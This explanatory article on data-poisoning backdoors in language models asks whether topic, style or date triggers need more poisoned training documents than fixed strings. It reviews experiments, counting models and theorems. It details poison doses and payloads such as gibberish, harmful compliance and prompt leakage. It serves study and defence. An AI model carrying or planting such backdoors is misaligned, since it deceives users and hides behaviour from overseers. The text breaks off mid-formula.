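# Do semantic and contextual backdoor triggers need more poisoned training examples than fixed token triggers?

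## Triggers, poison counts and three meanings of "more"

A backdoor in a language model is a planted behaviour, called the payload, that appears only when the input meets a certain condition, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model behaves normally, so the usual tests don't reveal the backdoor. Attackers usually plant backdoors through data poisoning, which means getting examples that pair the trigger with the payload into the training data, so that the model learns to link the two. This can happen in pretraining, when the model learns to predict text from an enormous corpus, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. It can also happen in fine-tuning, when a developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions or refuses harmful requests.

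*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The team planted a harmless backdoor in the models and released them for others to study. They added 25,600 English passages to the pretraining text in which a sequence of three Latin words is followed by French. Another 25,600 passages pair a different Latin sequence with German. The Latin words are the trigger and the change of language is the payload. On 1,000 new documents containing the French trigger, the 8-billion-parameter model switched to French 98.9% of the time.

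Other payloads are more harmful. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small models to agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested, but only when a certain phrase came before the question. Researchers have also planted backdoors that produce gibberish, slanted opinions or malicious computer commands.

The best-known measurement of how few poisoned documents a backdoor needs comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which found that 250 were enough across a wide range of model sizes. Its triggers were fixed strings, as were most others in the field, according to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026). A trigger can also be a subject, a writing style or the year in which someone uses the model, and a figure like 250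 may not carry over to these.

### A scale of triggers

The Latin words are a simple kind of trigger called a fixed-string trigger, an exact sequence of characters that almost never occurs in ordinary text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a run of ten unusual punctuation marks for the same reason. The model has to detect only one pattern of characters, and almost no clean examples teach it to ignore that pattern.

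An ordinary phrase is also an exact string, but people use it in normal writing. *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (Omar, 2023), a survey of early work on text classifiers, describes an attack in which inserting the word "screenplay" into a negative film review made the classifier label the review positive. The word is easy to spot, but honest reviewers also use it, and their reviews contradict the poison to the extent that they appear in the training data.

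Hu and colleagues also tested a trigger that was a family of strings, namely any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic. Such paths could occur naturally on a machine at that company, so the attacker would not need to insert the trigger once the model was in use. The model has to learn to detect the part that the paths share and ignore the rest of each one.

A semantic trigger depends on meaning, so many different wordings can activate it. The simplest example is an entity or a topic. Das and colleagues describe attacks in which any request about a chosen politician or company gets a slanted answer, so the model has to recognise what a text is about. How much an experiment requires this recognition depends on the wordings it uses. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for backdoor detection, the semantic trigger is a set of phrases for Joe Biden, such as "President Biden",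 "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden". A model could recognise all three by detecting either "Joe" or "Biden", so this trigger is closer to a short list of strings than to a concept.

Style and syntax are a different sort of semantic trigger, since the model has to recognise how a text is written, whatever its subject. *ToxScreen* includes a version in which the poisoned prompts are paraphrased in Gen-Z slang. For syntax, *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses an older attack called HiddenKiller, which rewrites sentences into an uncommon structure of a subordinate clause followed by a noun phrase and a verb phrase, as in "When the rain stopped, the children went outside." People also write such sentences naturally, so the trigger appears in ordinary text too.

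Contextual triggers are at the far end of the range. They depend on the situation of use, such as the date, the user or the place of deployment. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which the trigger is discussion of events after the model's deployment. They also raise the possibility of a backdoor against users from one socio-economic group, whose prompts share a recognisable writing style. The model has to infer a fact about its circumstances that may not be stated in any single word. Experimenters can make this inference easier. In *ToxScreen*, a sentence at the start or end of the prompt gives the year, which is 2027 in the poisoned prompts and 2026 in the clean ones. The trigger is nominally a date, but the model only has to detect one digit in a fixed sentence.

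This scale describes the trigger the attacker intended, but the model may learn a looser one. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) shuffled the three Latin words that make the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model switch to French. The planted order worked 98.9% of the time, four of the five other orders at least 96%, and the fifth, a complete reversal, 69.8%. When they instead scrambled the trigger's nine tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads), which broke up the words, only 12% of prompts still favoured French. The poison used a single word order, but the model had learned something like "these three words, in almost any order".

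Papers on backdoor attacks use inconsistent names for trigger types. Das and colleagues call a trigger "syntactic" when it consists of specific tokens, whereas *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) follows the other common usage, in which syntactic triggers are sentence structures. *Lethe* (2025) calls attacks that use a topic or a sentence structure "triggerless". A claim that syntactic triggers are easy to plant can therefore have two nearly opposite meanings.

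### Counting the poison

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the training data. The poisoning rate is their share of that data, measured in examples or tokens.

Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the corpus. They trained their smallest model, which has 600 million parameters, on about 12 billion tokens, and there 250 documents make up 0.0035%. The rate differs by a factor of about 22 only because the larger model's corpus contains more clean data.

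The standard measure of a backdoor's effect is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the payload appears. It is used alongside clean accuracy, the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves as it should. In Khilar's models, a working backdoor has a success rate near 100% and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 88%. A backdoor that ruined clean accuracy would be of little use, because the model's owner would notice.

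### Three questions in one

Suppose someone repeats the Gaperon experiment with a topic as the trigger instead of the Latin words, so that the model should switch to French whenever the text is about gardening. Whether this needs more poison is three separate questions, and their answers could differ.

One meaning of "more" concerns how many examples it takes until the trigger works at all. The experimenter measures this by testing the model on gardening texts much like the poisoned ones. If all the poisoned texts were about roses, a model that had only linked the word "rose" to French would pass this test.

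"More" can also refer to how many poisoned documents it takes until the trigger works on wordings the model has never seen, such as texts about compost when the poison dealt with roses and lawns. This question hardly arises for the Latin words, because the test uses the same trigger string as the poison and only the surrounding text is new. For a topic trigger, the number needed depends on how varied the poisoned documents are, which the poison count doesn't capture, since it is 250 whether the documents repeat one wording or vary it. Hu and colleagues tested their file-path trigger on paths that never occurred in the poison, and they spread the poisoned documents over 20 technical domains with 500 topics in each.

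The remaining question is how many examples it takes before the model no longer produces the payload on near misses, such as texts about farming or a novel that happens to open in a garden. Accidental activation is when the payload appears on inputs the attacker did not intend as triggers. Clean accuracy is a poor measure of it because ordinary test prompts are seldom close to the trigger, so Souly and colleagues also report accuracy on lookalike triggers. Lookalikes are easy to make for a fixed string. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Gaperon models' internal workings, used ten fake Latin triggers per language as controls, each with the same number of tokens as the real one and the same number per word. For a topic trigger, ordinary text already contains many lookalikes.

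Kulumba and colleagues' results on shuffled words show how the last two questions can conflict. A 96% success rate on word orders that the developers never planted counts as greater reach if the attacker wanted any order to work, but as accidental activation if the attacker wanted only one.

The poison count can also understate the work needed to make a trigger precise. A common way to teach a model what doesn't count as the trigger is to add contrast examples, which lack the trigger and show normal behaviour. Khilar used decoy phrases that share part of the trigger's wording but lead to honest answers. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues matched every poisoned example (a harmful request with the trigger, followed by compliance) with a clean one (a harmful request without it, followed by a refusal). A fine-tuning set with 250 poisoned examples thus also holds 250 contrast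 examples, which the poison count leaves out. If abstract triggers need many more contrast examples than strings do, two studies could report the same poison count for attacks that take very different amounts of work.

### Units of dose

Counts of examples, documents and tokens measure different things. In its summary of the experiments by Souly and colleagues, Anthropic points out that an attacker who could get a single page into the corpus could make that page longer, which would raise the token count but leave the document count at one. Token counts are also an imperfect measure, because only some of the tokens teach the model the backdoor. In the language-switching experiments by Souly and colleagues, each poisoned sample is 2,048 tokens long, of which a few are the trigger, 300 are the German translation and the rest are ordinary English.

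Published shares can be hard to interpret for the same reason. Godey and colleagues give the "trigger" share of all tokens for their 8-billion-parameter model as 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, in a column headed as a percentage. With 51,200 poisoned passages in a corpus of 2 to 4 trillion tokens, that percentage means 10 to 20 tokens per passage, about enough for the Latin words and little else. If the figure is instead a plain fraction, it means 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per passage, which would be the whole passage.

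The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs also depends on how they are spread across training batches. A model updates its parameters after each batch, and Souly and colleagues tested batches in which 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples were poisoned. The backdoor needed more poisoned examples when that share was higher. The researchers guess that the number of consecutive updates on poisoned data matters, and packing the same examples into fewer batches means fewer updates. They expect the effect to be small in realistic attacks, where a batch would rarely contain many poisoned examples. It could matter a good deal in small fine-tuning experiments.

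Pretraining and fine-tuning studies also tend to use different scales. Das and colleagues count poisoning rates of up to 5% of fine-tuning examples as low. Hu and colleagues budget poison in tokens, using at most 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or 100 million tokens. Their smallest dose, 0.0005%, is 500,000 tokens. That is close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, though the reported rates, 0.0005% and 0.00016%, differ by about a factor of three.

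### Payloads and success rates

Success rates are also hard to compare, because the payload affects both how hard a backdoor is to plant and how researchers score it. For their gibberish payload, Souly and colleagues measure how much the trigger raises perplexity, a score of how unpredictable the generated text is, and count an increase above 50 as a success instead of reporting a success rate. For the language switch, they report the percentage of outputs that change language. Some payloads cannot be scored during pretraining. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, for example, becomes visible only after safety training, because pretraining itself teaches a model to continue harmful prompts with harmful text.

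The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Hu and colleagues draw 32 responses to each prompt and count a success if the payload appears in any of them, because they reason that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times. If the payload appears with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)³². A payload that appears on 2% of attempts then has a 48% success rate, and one that appears on 8% has a 93% success rate. A weak backdoor therefore looks strong when this rate is compared with a single-attempt rate from another study.

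Das and colleagues offer the clearest evidence that the payload itself affects how hard a backdoor is to plant. They planted biased opinions with token triggers and with topic triggers, and with both types it was harder to make the model favourable towards a subject than to make it negative. Someone who compared a topic trigger for praise with a string trigger for gibberish could therefore mistake the difficulty of planting praise for a difficulty with topic triggers.

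A fair comparison changes only the trigger and keeps the payload, the amount of poison and the test the same. Hu and colleagues come close, using the same payload and token budget for punctuation marks and file paths. Their test still differs in one way, because the punctuation marks appear in a block of pasted context, while the file path is part of the user's own request.

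## Theory: why an abstract trigger might cost more, and why it might cost less

When a trigger also occurs in ordinary training text, the clean examples that contain it counteract the poisoned ones. For example, the word "screenplay" also appears in honest film reviews. A simple count shows how many more poisoned examples an attack could need as a result.

### A counting model

Suppose an attacker adds *n* poisoned documents to *N* clean ones, and a fraction *f* of the clean documents contain the trigger by chance. Then *n* + *fN* documents contain the trigger, and the payload follows it in a share *n* / (*n* + *fN*) of them. A model that learned only this frequency would produce the payload after the trigger at that rate.

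If clean text never contains the trigger string, *f* is 0 and 100% of the documents containing the trigger are poisoned, whatever the corpus size *N*. This is why a constant poison count can work. A common name also appears in clean text, so making a share *s* of the documents that contain it poisoned takes *n* = *fN* × *s*/(1 − *s*) poisoned documents. The poison count therefore has to grow in proportion to the corpus, which keeps the poisoning rate constant.

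Suppose each document has 1,000 tokens and a politician's name occurs in 1 clean document in 100,000. The smallest and largest corpora of Souly and colleagues, with 12 billion and 260 billion tokens, would then contain 12 million and 260 million documents.

| Invented example | 12 million documents | 260 million documents |
|---|---|---|
| Clean documents with the name | 120 | 2,600 |
| Payload share with 250 poisoned documents | 68% | 9% |
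| Poisoned documents needed for a 50% share | 120 | 2,600 |
| Poisoned documents needed for a 90% share | 1,080 | 23,400 |

The same trigger can therefore be rare for one model and common for another. In the small corpus, 250 poisoned documents match the number of clean documents containing a trigger that occurs in 1 document in 48,000. In the large corpus, 250 poisoned documents match the number for a trigger that occurs in only about 1 in a million.

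A payload can become the most likely continuation with less than a 50% share. If the payload is one fixed phrase and the clean documents continue in thousands of different ways, a 9% share may be enough. A model that always picks the most likely continuation would then produce the payload every time. This advantage is smaller for a payload that takes many forms, such as a slanted opinion.

The formula also underestimates how much poison rare strings need, because it gives a share of 100% after a single poisoned document. Souly and colleagues could not plant their gibberish backdoor with 100 documents, though 250 worked. Hu and colleagues needed far more for their malicious commands. In single runs on a 100-billion-token corpus, they tried 2,500 and 50,000 poisoned documents with the rare punctuation trigger. After the last stage of training, the payload appeared on at most 1.4% of prompts,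 even with 32 attempts at each. Rarity removes the competition from clean text, but the model still has to learn to link the trigger to the payload. The number of poisoned documents this takes depends on the payload and on how the attacker writes them.

A rough correction is to add a fixed number of documents, *n*₀, for learning the trigger, so the attacker needs about *n*₀ + *fN* documents for a 50% share. With *n*₀ at 250, the invented name needs 370 documents in the small corpus and 2,850 in the large one, or 1.5 and 11 times as many as a rare string. Measurements on text classifiers partly support this relationship. *BFClass* (2021) reports that the poison needed rises almost linearly as the trigger word becomes more common, while *BadNL* (2020) found only a slight advantage for rarer words.

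Adding clean data can also strengthen a backdoor, an effect that no count of mentions captures. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments in which a trigger should make the model answer in German. A run on poisoned examples alone never produced more than 2.0% German answers, although the formula gives a share of 100%. Mixing in clean examples made the backdoor stronger. In tests on Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open chat model, even random integers worked as clean examples if they had the same format as the original number sequences. General instruction data without number sequences gave 0%. Clean data may have strengthened the backdoor partly because training was close to unstable when most examples were poisoned, so the result may be specific to this setup.

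### The rest of the context

A language model predicts each token from all the text before it, whereas the counting model assumes that it uses only the trigger. The comparison should therefore be between whole texts. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a text *x* among the poisoned documents and *q*(*x*) its probability among the clean ones. An ideal predictor would then give the poison a weight of *np*(*x*) / (*np*(*x*) + *Nq*(*x*)). *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) uses the same ratio of clean to poisoned density to derive what a classifier learns from poisoned data, assuming the classifier is optimal for that data.

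The counting model assumes that poisoned documents look just like clean documents about the same politician, apart from the payload. Suppose instead that all 250 poisoned documents are questions put to an assistant, while 99% of the 2,600 clean documents are news reports and similar prose. That leaves only 26 clean documents in question form, so the payload's share among questions is 250/276, or 91%, instead of 9%. An attacker would then need far fewer poisoned documents to reach a given share, but the backdoor would work only on prompts that resemble the poison.

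By the same reasoning, an unusual combination of common features can behave like a rare string. If three features each occur independently in 1 document in 1,000, all three appear together in 1 document in a billion, so the expected number among the 260 million clean documents is 0.26. Real features are seldom independent, so the true number could be much higher. The model also has to learn that all three features are necessary, but clean text helps because each feature appears in about 260,000 clean documents that show normal behaviour.

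The trigger condition doesn't need to involve particular words. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used input length as the trigger. On Gemma-3-4B, the success rate was 96.88% when the trigger was one exact length and 99.49% when it was any length above a threshold. Success levelled off near 100% at a poisoning rate of about 5%. That rate is high by pretraining standards, but the experiment shows that a model can link a payload to a property that no single token carries.

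### Many wordings, and where the trigger ends

Even if clean text didn't compete with the poisoned examples, a topic could need more of them than a fixed string because people can express a topic in many ways. In the worst case, the model learns each wording separately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a topic has 100 wordings, the ten most common make up 80% of mentions, and each wording needs 250 poisoned documents. Covering 80% of mentions would take 2,500 documents, and covering the other 20% would take 22,500 more. In the best case, the model treats all the wordings as one trigger, and 250 documents are enough.

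Choosing the poisoned documents at random from natural mentions can also leave some wordings out. A wording that makes up 1% of mentions has an 8% chance of being absent from 250 random documents, and one that makes up 0.1% has a 78% chance. The backdoor will then work on the missing wordings only if the model generalises to them from the others.

An abstract trigger might also need more poisoned examples because it is ambiguous. If every poisoned document is about Joe Biden, the trigger could be the man, American presidents or politicians in general. All of these rules fit the poison equally well, whether there are 250 documents or 25,000, because any document about Biden is also about a president and a politician. Training adjusts the model according to its errors on the documents in front of it, so an overly broad rule is corrected only when it leads to a wrong prediction on some document.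 Training doesn't include the inference a statistician might make, that 250 random documents about politicians would hardly all concern Biden. If he accounted for 1 in 20 mentions of politicians, even five random ones would all be about him only once in 3.2 million tries.

Pretraining data contains many such documents. If other politicians appear in 1 clean document in 1,000, the large corpus has 260,000 documents that show normal behaviour around them. The clean text that makes a common name harder to poison therefore also teaches the model which inputs should not set off the backdoor, without any work by the attacker. A fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples may not mention any politicians, and then the attacker has to write the contrast examples or accept a loose trigger. Even a fixed string can be learned too loosely. The Gaperon models, for example, responded to the Latin words in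 the wrong order.

### The concept may already be there

On the other hand, a semantic trigger could need fewer poisoned examples than a fixed string, because the model may have learned to recognise the topic before it is poisoned. A model trained on billions of documents has probably learned to treat "President Biden" and "the 46th president" as references to the same person, because doing so helps it predict text. If some internal feature is active whenever the text is about Biden, the poisoned examples only have to attach a behaviour to that feature. A string of random punctuation has no such feature, so the model has to learn both to detect the string and how to respond to it.

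Varying the wording of the poisoned documents would help the model identify the concept as the trigger. If 250 documents use ten wordings equally often, each wording appears with the payload 25 times and the concept appears with it 250 times, so the concept is the most consistent signal. If all the documents use the same wording, the words and the concept predict the payload equally well, and the training data doesn't favor either one.

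This argument depends on when the model sees the poison. Early in pretraining, the model hasn't yet learned the concept, so it can't link the poison to it. More importantly, a model usually learns a concept because clean text mentions it often, and in the counting model those mentions compete with the poison. The two effects can be separated only if the model learns the concept in one training stage and sees the poison in another. For example, a model can learn who Biden is from thousands of pretraining documents and then be fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. If 1 example in 100,000 mentions him, that set would contain 0.1 mentions on average. With the concept already learned and almost no competing mentions, semantic triggers should need the fewest poisoned examples in fine-tuning. However, the poison still has to override the normal behaviour around the name that the model learned in pretraining.

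### Theorems for triggers outside the clean data

Manoj and Blum (2021) proved in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs can stay constant as the training set grows, four years before the experiments by Souly and colleagues. They study classifiers with two labels, such as a spam filter, where the attacker adds a mark to spam emails and labels them as legitimate. The proof assumes that some available classifier labels all clean data correctly, that each label covers at least 2% of the data, and that the learner picks the classifier with the fewest training errors.

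The result depends on memorization capacity, which Manoj and Blum define as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs on which the learner can fit any labels while still classifying clean data correctly. If the capacity for marked inputs is zero, no attack of this kind can succeed. If it is at least one, on the order of (VC + log(1/δ))/ε poisoned examples are enough, however many clean examples there are. Here ε is the share of marked inputs on which the backdoor may fail, δ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and VC is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the learner's classifiers can label in every possible way.

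This theorem corresponds to *f* = 0 in the counting model. The poisoned classifier has to agree with the correct one on clean data with probability 1, so the marked inputs must have probability zero in clean data. A made-up string nearly meets this condition, but the theorem doesn't apply to a politician's name, which appears too often in clean data.

The other assumptions fit language models poorly. Ordinary text has no single correct continuation, and pretraining doesn't bring the error on every document to zero. The bound is also very loose. A linear classifier on 4,096 features has a VC dimension of 4,097, so allowing the backdoor to fail 10% of the time gives about 41,000 poisoned examples, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The bound is even larger for larger models, whereas 250 documents were enough at every model size that Souly and colleagues tested. Both results can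 hold because the bound is a sufficient number of examples, and a smaller number may be enough. The VC dimension is a property of the learner, so a string and a topic that both lay outside the clean data would get the same bound. The bound therefore can't show whether an abstract trigger needs more poisoned examples.

### Theorems for triggers inside the clean data

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) allows the trigger to overlap with clean data. The attacker poisons each training example with probability ρ, adding the same shift to every poisoned input and changing its label to the target. The paper's upper bound on the error for triggered inputs has two parts. The first is the model's error on the whole poisoned dataset, divided by ρ. The second is the probability that clean inputs lie far out along the trigger's direction,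 divided by a power of ρ. When that power is 1, the second part is much like *fN*/*n*, the number of clean mentions per poisoned document in the counting model.

The bound is of little use at the poisoning rates in pretraining experiments. With 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, ρ is about one in a million, so the bound guarantees nothing unless the error on the whole dataset is below one in a million.

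Wang and colleagues also work out which triggers are best when ρ stays fixed and the dataset grows. If the clean data are Gaussian, the best trigger points in the direction in which they vary least, and its squared length must grow with the logarithm of the number of training examples. Going from 12 million to 260 million examples would require a trigger only about 9% longer. If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction works. Both results favour triggers that are unlike clean data, but neither applies when the number of poisoned examples is constant, because ρ then shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. Wang and colleagues leave that case open and conjecture that the answer depends on the data and the learning algorithm.

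Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, do treat a shrinking rate, and they prove that a single poisoned example can be enough. For linear classifiers, the length *r* of that example has to satisfy

*r* > ½ (*n*τ*R* + √(*n*²τ²*R*² + 4/*C*)),

where *n* is now the size of the training set, *R* is the greatest length of a clean input, *C* is a training setting and τ limits how closely any clean input points in the poison's direction. If τ is 0, the condition becomes *r* > 1/√*C* and the size of the training set no longer matters. If τ is above 0, the required length grows almost in proportion to *n*. With *R* = *C* = 1 and τ = 0.01, it is about 100 for 10,000 clean examples and about 10,000 for a million.

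In the counting model, a trigger with no overlap with clean data also needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, and any overlap makes that number grow with the dataset. Peinemann and colleagues instead let the attacker use one example with enormous values, which is possible when the data are lists of numbers. An attacker poisoning text can't make a word 10,000 times stronger, and can only repeat it or write more documents. The theorem also assumes that the attacker knows the size of the training set and several details of the training method.

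In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) try to explain the constant poison counts that Souly and colleagues found. Their learner is a single artificial neuron, *w*·*x* + (β/2)(*u*·*x*)² + *c*, that separates two Gaussian clouds of points. The attacker shifts a fraction π of one class by a trigger of strength α and changes the labels of those points. If the neuron is purely linear, success depends on πα². If it can also adapt its feature direction *u* to the trigger, success depends on πα⁴. Cutting the poisoned fraction by a factor of 100 then requires a trigger 3.2 times as strong, compared with 10 times for the linear neuron.

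This is a weaker explanation than the paper claims. For a trigger of fixed strength, πα⁴ falls in proportion to π, just as πα² does, so the attack still gets weaker as clean data accumulate. In this theory, offsetting the 22-fold fall in the poisoning rate across Souly and colleagues' models would require a trigger 2.2 times as strong, but they used the same kind of fixed string throughout. The analysis also assumes unlimited data, so it includes the share of poisoned examples but not their number. Seddik and Seddik's tests used small image datasets with at least 1% of the class poisoned, thousands of times the rate in the largest language model.

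The theory gives some support to the idea that a trigger needs fewer poisoned examples when it uses a concept the model already has. The neuron can detect the trigger through its squared term only if *u* overlaps with the trigger's direction. With a poisoned fraction of one in a million, an overlap of about 3% of the maximum is enough to make this route the more efficient one. If a trained model already has a feature that responds to a topic, that feature would act as a well-aligned *u*.

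Seddik and Seddik's account of how overlap with clean data affects a trigger is inconsistent. They write that a trigger needs less strength in directions where clean data vary a lot, but their formula implies the opposite. In the formula, the required strength is proportional to 1/*T*, where *T* is the square root of *v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*, *v* is the trigger's direction and Σ measures the variation of clean data. A direction with variance 4 has *T* = ½ and one with variance ¼ has *T* = 2, so the trigger needs only a quarter of the strength in the direction with less variation. The formula is consistent with the result of Wang and colleagues and with *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), which also finds the direction of least variation most effective for a broader family of linear models on Gaussian data.

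*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* adds that, in these models, if the trigger at test time has a fixed size, such as a sticker on a road sign, success peaks when the training trigger is moderately strong. Very strong training triggers make the poisoned examples easy to classify, which can reduce their influence on the model. Wang and colleagues found that larger triggers always help, but they used the same trigger in training and testing. In text, the equivalent might be poisoned examples that name their topic in every sentence, which could leave the model unresponsive to a passing mention. That is a guess, since neither theory deals with language.

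All of these theories except Manoj and Blum's also assume that the trigger is a fixed shift of the input, which a topic is not. Wang and colleagues note that the input could be an internal representation instead of the raw data. If "about Biden" were a direction in that representation, the topic would be roughly a fixed shift, and the theory would apply. The topic would then need many poisoned examples in pretraining, because pretraining text varies a good deal along such a direction. It would need few in fine-tuning data that never mention politicians, because those data would hardly vary along it.

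## Pretraining experiments: rare strings and ordinary strings

The published pretraining experiments give good evidence that a fixed number of documents can plant a fixed-string trigger, but they don't include a fair comparison between a string and a topic. They do include one comparison between a rare string and a more ordinary trigger, but it is hard to interpret.

### Gibberish after a string, preferences about a topic

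In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots by post-training them on clean data only, first with supervised fine-tuning on good answers and then with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

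Three of the attacks used a trigger string, one to make the model produce gibberish, one to make it repeat its prompt (which could expose confidential instructions), and one to make it comply with harmful requests. After post-training, the gibberish attack still worked on up to 100% of prompts. The prompt-repeating attack also survived, and in models above 1 billion parameters it leaked more text than a handwritten extraction attack did on clean models. The harmful-request attack had no measurable effect on safety, although the trigger often made the answers incoherent. All three attacks used the same kind of trigger and the same dose, so the behavior each one targeted probably accounts for most of the difference in results.

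The fourth attack had no trigger string. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 comparisons, half between rival products and half factual, such as which of two continents is larger. They chose which product to promote at random, and in the factual comparisons they always promoted the false answer. They generated 50 questions about each comparison, put 40 in the poisoned data and kept 10 for testing. The attack counted as successful on a question if the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted side than to one favouring the other side. After post-training, poisoned models still favoured the promoted side more often than clean models did.

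Zhang and colleagues describe this as a change in the model's behaviour for everyone, not a backdoor. It still resembles a semantic trigger, because a preference for one printer brand over another can show up only when someone asks about the two brands. The test questions used wordings that were not in the poison. So there was evidence by 2024 that pretraining poison can attach a behaviour to a topic and that the behaviour carries over to new wordings.

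The experiment doesn't show how much poison this takes, since 0.1% was the only dose. If the poison was split equally among the 100 comparisons, each received about 1 million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus. That was also the lowest dose at which the gibberish attack clearly worked. The match is weak evidence that topics and strings need similar amounts, because the test for topics is easier to pass. Comparing the probabilities of two sentences can detect a slight preference that would rarely change what the model writes, whereas the test for strings counts only outputs that have turned into gibberish. Zhang and colleagues report no test on related questions, such as one of the two brands against a third.

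*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested several doses of a similar attack, which used public discussions to promote one entity over another. A clean model with 65 million parameters chose the promoted entity 55.3% of the time. Poisoning 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the tokens raised this by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning, the gains fell to 1.8, 5.5 and 7.4 points. Using a hundred times as much poison made the effect about six times as large before fine-tuning and four times as large after it.

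The gibberish string, by contrast, worked about as well at 0.01% of tokens as at 0.1% in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, so its effect had already levelled off. A gradual curve roughly matches what the counting model predicts for a subject that clean text also discusses, although a preference measured in probabilities might shift gradually anyway. When the curve is gradual, the number of documents needed depends on how large a shift the attacker wants.

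### 250 documents at every size

Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so their results can't show whether the poisoning rate or the poison count matters. Souly and colleagues designed their experiment to find out. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for matching data to model size. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

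Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a short made-up tag (the trigger) and several hundred random tokens. The test compared the perplexity of the model's continuations of 300 clean excerpts with and without the tag.

No run with 100 documents produced a working backdoor. With 250 or 500 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training, above the threshold of 50 for visible damage. The last two columns of this table show when the backdoor appeared in the 250-document runs. They are approximate readings from charts published by Anthropic, which took part in the study.

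| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned documents seen when gibberish began | Perplexity increase late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 190 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 110 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 140–150 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 140–150 | 400–500 |

The number of poisoned documents needed doesn't rise as the poisoned share of the training data falls. The smallest model was the slowest to learn the backdoor, so 250 documents may be close to the minimum for that model. With 500 documents, the curves for the four model sizes nearly coincide and begin to climb after 20–25% of training, when the models had seen 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

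In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether the model was trained on half, the usual amount, or twice the usual amount of data. These runs change the amount of clean text while keeping the model the same. They therefore support the claim that the number of poisoned documents needed is constant more directly than the comparison across model sizes, in which the model and the corpus grow together.

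"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the experiment doesn't locate the minimum precisely, because Souly and colleagues tested 100 and 250 poisoned documents and nothing in between. The curves suggest a threshold in that range, and it could vary by nearly a factor of two between models without contradicting the results.

### Changing the mixture, and testing lookalikes

To check the result with another payload, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from about halfway through its original run and added documents in which three Latin words precede a switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% over 300 training steps. The attack's success was similar across poisoning rates once the model had trained on the same number of poisoned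 examples.

They also started from three checkpoints, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean data, and trained each on fully poisoned batches. All three had a high success rate after four batches, so a fourfold difference in earlier clean training had no visible effect. With 1,024 sequences in a batch, four batches are about 4,100 poisoned sequences, far more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. Poisoning whole batches uses examples inefficiently, and the payload is also different. The count is constant when only the amount of clean data changes, but it can differ between backdoors.

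The Pythia experiments also measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar-looking but wrong trigger on which the model stays in English. Fully poisoned batches left clean accuracy unchanged but reduced near-trigger accuracy somewhat, so the model had learned the trigger slightly too loosely. When training continued on clean text, near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to almost 100%, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. The clean text probably contained few or no similar strings, so this recovery can't depend much on examples that directly contrast them with the real trigger. Because of the recovery, a test straight after poisoning may overstate how often a pretrained backdoor will fire by accident.

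In fine-tuning, the payload was compliance with harmful requests and the trigger was the same three Latin words. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, on datasets with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. The success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. They fitted a formula to the results, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and β the poison count:

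success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β)

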